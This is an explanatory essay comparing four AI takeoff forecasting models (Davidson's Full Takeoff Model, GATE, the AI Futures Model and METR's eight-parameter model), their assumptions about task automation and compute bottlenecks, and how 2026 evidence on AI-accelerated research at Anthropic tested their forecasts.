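Takeoff forecasts require numerical assumptions about which research tasks will stay hard to automate and how much a chip shortage will limit experiments, though nobody knows either. Modellers choose most of these numbers by judgement and simulate the rest. Four models show how much the forecasts depend on these choices: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's GATE, the AI Futures Model, and a much smaller model from METR.

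All four keep at least some tasks separate and use effective compute as the capability scale that determines which tasks AI can do. Their forecasts still differ by years, so much of the disagreement must come from something other than the number of dimensions.

### The Full Takeoff Model

In Davidson's medium case, AI takes 5.0 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Without AI speeding up research, this would take 14.0 years. In his short case, where full automation comes sooner, takeoff is faster with AI's help (3.7 years) but slower without it (16.5 years). AI's help therefore shortens takeoff by a factor of nearly three in the medium case and more than four in the short one.

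The *Takeoff speeds report* also forecasts the effect on the economy, using the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of these ratios would be 3 or 4 (his threshold for fast takeoff was 4) and that later ones would settle slightly below 2. He put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but also thought it plausible that every ratio would stay below 2.

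A simplified calculation shows how the effective FLOP gap and the elasticity of substitution affect the length of takeoff. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without AI's help, with better algorithms accounting for 0.2 of that, and that AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. Suppose also that AIs are so plentiful that research always runs at the maximum speed the elasticity allows, and that the automated share rises steadily from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap. The table gives the length of takeoff in years.

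| Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | No help from AI | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity of 1/2 | Elasticity of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

These times are too short because the calculation ignores that discoveries get harder, but they still show how takeoff time depends on the gap and the elasticity. Takeoff time is proportional to the gap, so it varies eightfold across Davidson's plausible range of one to eight orders of magnitude. Raising the elasticity from near zero to two thirds shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The table has no column for an elasticity of one or more, or for a one-dimensional model, because in those cases unlimited AI labour would make research infinitely fast from the start.

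In Davidson's model, making the hardest tasks harder can cause the easiest ones to be automated sooner. This counterintuitive result comes from a shortcut in how Davidson draws the training curve, and there is no evidence that real tasks are linked in this way.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's additions to the biological anchors framework moved the median date for full automation from 2053 to 2043. (Others give 2040 as his model's original date.) Even 2043 now seems late, mainly because computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. With updated figures for both, and no change in how it treats tasks, the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier.

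### GATE

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, resembles Davidson's model in most respects. It also estimates the effective compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain, splits research into tasks, and includes a gap between 20% and 100% automation. With its median settings, it predicts full automation in 2034.

GATE's main addition is the economy, with earnings from automation paying for more chips instead of Davidson's "wake-up" among investors driving the spending. Economic bottlenecks can therefore slow takeoff even if research has none, because they reduce the return on each new chip. The AI Futures Model and METR's small model leave out this feedback loop.

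### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model divides AI software research into coding and *research taste*, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

The model divides coding into tasks, and AI takes over a rising share of them along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. A constant-elasticity formula combines the work of people and AIs, with a default elasticity of one third. At that value, automating half of all coding tasks can multiply coding labour by at most 2.8. The benefit to research is smaller because extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns. To account for this, the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, which reduces the factor of 2.8 to 1.7.

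Coding labour then combines with computing power to produce experiments. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, so a fixed stock of chips eventually limits the number of experiments. The modellers are very unsure where that limit lies. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to about 200 times.

Research taste enters as a single number that multiplies everything else:

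research effort = research taste × experiments

In this formula, doubling taste doubles research effort however scarce chips are, whereas better coders add little when a laboratory has too few chips. Under the original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. In the model, AIs replace researchers with worse taste, and the AIs' taste keeps improving as effective compute grows.

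Taste is therefore the one-dimensional part of the model. An AI that is very good at choosing research directions but very bad at working out why an experiment failed gets a single intermediate score. If these are separate tasks, and people are still needed for one of them, the model overstates how much AI can gain from improving at the other.

Once AI has replaced all human researchers, progress can accelerate through better research taste alone, without more chips or better coding. This happens if taste improves faster than further improvements become harder to find. With median settings, each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19% but makes the next improvement about 24% harder to find, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the original simulations, taste improves fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last.

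Small differences in how doubling times change have large effects on the length of a takeoff. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings take 13 years. They take about 19 months if each doubling instead takes 30% less time than the one before, as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. In the full model, growth in computing power shortens the slower path, so a fast takeoff doesn't strictly require acceleration from taste alone.

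The original forecasts cover the time from AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff to superintelligence, which the model defines as AI that is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that this transition would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His own median was about two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was about one and a half.

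The clearest test of a single assumption varies how fast AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo set this parameter at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Lifland told AI Futures Project readers that putting his value into Kokotajlo's version, with nothing else changed, lengthens takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years. He calls it by far the most important parameter for takeoff.

Takeoff is also slower in this model when it starts later, largely because the supply of computing power is growing more slowly by then. When the modellers delayed full coding automation to about 2040, takeoff lasted 4.2 years, compared with 2.7 years in a run with faster progress in coding. Takeoff again lasted 4.2 years when they produced almost the same delay by changing a different parameter.

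In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate training runs, so a better algorithm now improves a company's best AI only when the company trains a new one. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Davidson and others had assumed that software gains feed back almost immediately, which is reasonable for an algorithm that lets an existing AI run on less compute but not for one that makes the next AI smarter.

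The same update introduced a simpler way to predict when AI will fully automate coding. It extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess would then take 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. With an initial uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, it would take 13 months. This extrapolation is one-dimensional because it tracks a single number, regardless of which tasks produce the uplift. It gave similar dates to two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue. Some of that agreement may be accidental, because the modellers chose the inputs to all three.

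### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, uses eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, objected in particular to the larger model's reliance on time horizons. One setting in that model, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

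The small model treats coding and taste as parts of the same pool of tasks. Research output is:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, f is the automated share and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research gains from extra labour and extra computing. The first term assumes that research needs tasks in fixed proportions, which is the strictest kind of bottleneck, and that AIs finish their tasks so quickly that only the time people spend on the remaining ones matters. But the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is one, so neither can cap research on its own.

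Kwa also assumed that the automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Despite these cautious assumptions, in the median simulation AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 (Kwa gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). By 2035, in most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times today's and AI software is at least a thousand times more efficient. These gains require neither full coding automation nor superhuman research taste.

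In Kwa's projection, computing power explains most of the increase in research output. At the middle of his ranges, the exponent on labor (α) is about 0.21 and the exponent on computing power (ζ) is about 0.69. A laboratory has nearly 1,000 times as much computing power in 2035 as at the start of 2026, which multiplies research output by about 115. Raising the share of tasks that AI does from 40% to 99.9% would give people 600 times as long for each remaining task, but this multiplies output by only about 4. A forecaster could therefore accept that AI will do almost all research within a decade and still believe that most of the progress will come from more computing power.

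This also explains why Kwa's dates barely change when weight shifts between labour and computing, since both inputs grow quickly. The dates depend more on two other assumptions: how much harder software progress becomes as software improves, and how much efficiency AI must gain to take over more tasks. Kwa's range for the second assumption implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5- to 67-fold efficiency gain.

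Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His simulations support this for the ranges he chose, but those ranges are educated guesses, and the result also depends partly on his choice of an S-shaped curve. The curve assumes that once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. If a tenth of research requires something that more effective compute doesn't provide, automation would level off at 90% and the 2032 date would be wrong. Kwa also says the model forecasts when AI will automate research, not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

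### Differences from tasks and from other inputs

The published models differ in so many ways that comparing their predicted dates can't isolate the effect of using one dimension or several. METR's model is small enough to change one part at a time. Kwa estimates that in early 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The table assumes that this pace continues and that AI already does most of the research. It compares how much each input would multiply yearly research output, with and without separate tasks.

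| | AI labour interchangeable | Tasks in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective labour from AI | 13 times a year | 2.5 times a year |
| Resulting growth in research output | 1.7 times a year | 1.2 times a year |
| Growth in research output from more computing power | 1.9 times a year | 1.9 times a year |

The first column changes only Kwa's labour term, replacing it with a simple sum of people and AIs. After five years at these rates, research output would be nearly six times higher in this one-dimensional version than in Kwa's, but growth in computing power contributes more than AI labour in both.

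With a fixed stock of chips, neither version would produce ever faster progress at Kwa's middle values. Each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about 57% harder, and the extra AI labour makes up for only about 16% in the one-dimensional version and 5% in the other. Progress in the one-dimensional version can accelerate only in a small part of his ranges, where labour matters most and discoveries get harder most slowly. A model that gives experiments enough weight can treat all AI labour as interchangeable and still predict no software explosion.

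Two other differences between Kwa's and Davidson's forecasts have opposite effects on takeoff speed. On Kwa's curve, going from 20% to 99% automation takes about seven orders of magnitude of effective compute, compared with Davidson's best guess of four from 20% to 100%. But Kwa starts with effective compute growing by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, going from 20% to 99% takes about seven years if AI doesn't speed up progress any further, half the 14.0 years in Davidson's medium case without AI's help. The faster growth more than offsets the larger compute requirement, so a forecaster who thinks AI's abilities are more uneven can still predict a faster takeoff.

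The AI Futures Project's own revisions offer another comparison. Its earlier model, made for *AI 2027*, came close to being one-dimensional. It represented AI's contribution as a single multiplier on research progress and filled in the values between the present and full coding automation by interpolation. With median settings, the new model reaches a superhuman coder about five years later than the old one. The modellers attribute those years roughly as follows:

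- About one year comes from revised parameters, mostly for time horizons.
- About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation.
- About one year comes from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year comes from counting experiments as a separate input.

Some of the two-year item comes from making software progress get harder over time, which the old model failed to do, and about half of the rest comes from fixing a bug. The new way of calculating how much partly capable AI helps therefore accounts for at most one year of the five. Separating experiments from labour had at least as much effect as separating coding tasks from one another.

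### What 2026 has tested

Most takeoff forecasts concern events that haven't happened, but the dates covered by the early part of several forecast curves have now passed. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them.

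Progress was soon faster than the more cautious AI Futures Model had predicted. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought necessary for this automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This reduction is a judgement about how hard the remaining coding tasks are, which can't be determined from time horizons alone.

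METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a harder test in November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

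The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Benchmark-based estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't examine most of the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

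If METR's estimates are right, the AI Futures Model was badly wrong about 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

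Part of this revision comes from keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also require a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moves later, because AI's contribution must then have grown more slowly than in most of the simulations that fit November alone. This filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. A result with a probability below 4% is also a reason to doubt the structure, and the team's preliminary search for what went wrong didn't reach a firm conclusion.

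METR's eight-parameter model would have done no better. At Kwa's middle values, AI does about 56% of research tasks by November 2026 and makes research about 1.2 times as fast. For AI to make research 1.7 times as fast, people would need to have 12 times as much time for each remaining task, so AI would have to do 92% of the work. Even with the highest weight on labour in Kwa's range, AI would have to do 78%. In August, Anthropic put the share of work that needs only high-level human supervision at 26%. So either AI's contribution is smaller than METR thinks, or labour matters more and experiments less than both models assume.

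Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI's contribution is smaller. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A laboratory has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli finds that doubling computation for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI.

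Tadepalli also doubts staff reports of enormous gains. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. This calculation fits a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of headcount, so making everyone seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI. By the same rule, that AI makes them only 1.3 times as fast. However, OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so this figure excludes any gain from GPT-5.2 itself.

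Respondents to the polls and the survey had to imagine working without something they use every day. METR's benchmark estimate is a better guide to the total acceleration, but it can't separate the effects of AI labour and extra experiments unless Anthropic reveals how it has used its chips. For now, an AI-driven acceleration well above 1.2 seems possible but unproven. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the same report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires capabilities to improve at twice their fastest earlier rate. She says a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year.

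The AI Futures Model assumes that once AI surpasses people at AI research, it will go on to surpass them at nearly all cognitive work as effective compute grows. Even a large acceleration in AI research would not test this assumption. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a slow takeoff often dispute it, because other kinds of work may require data that AI research doesn't supply. METR's assessment has no bearing on this dispute, because it could be right about Anthropic even if the model's single capability scale fails for work outside the laboratory.

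### The forecasts compared

The table includes the *AI 2027* model because it is the closest of these forecasts to a one-dimensional one. Dates and durations are from before the 2026 revisions.

| Model | Treated as one quantity | Split by task | Main bottlenecks | Original prediction | Assumption with the most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Capability scale | Research and the wider economy | Unautomated tasks and physical capital | 5.0 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the medium case | Effective FLOP gap |
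| GATE (2025) | Capability scale | Research and the wider economy | Unautomated tasks and the returns on investment | Full automation in 2034 | Effective compute needed for full automation |
| *AI 2027* model (April 2025) | AI's multiplier on research progress | Nothing | Discoveries getting harder | Superintelligence within about a year of full coding automation | How much AI speeds up research at each milestone |
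| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Research taste and the capability scale | Coding | Unautomated coding tasks and computing power for experiments | 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of full coding automation, on Lifland's settings | How fast research taste improves |
| METR's model (February 2026) | Capability scale | AI research | Unautomated tasks, in fixed proportions | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 | How fast software progress gets harder, and how much efficiency each further task requires |
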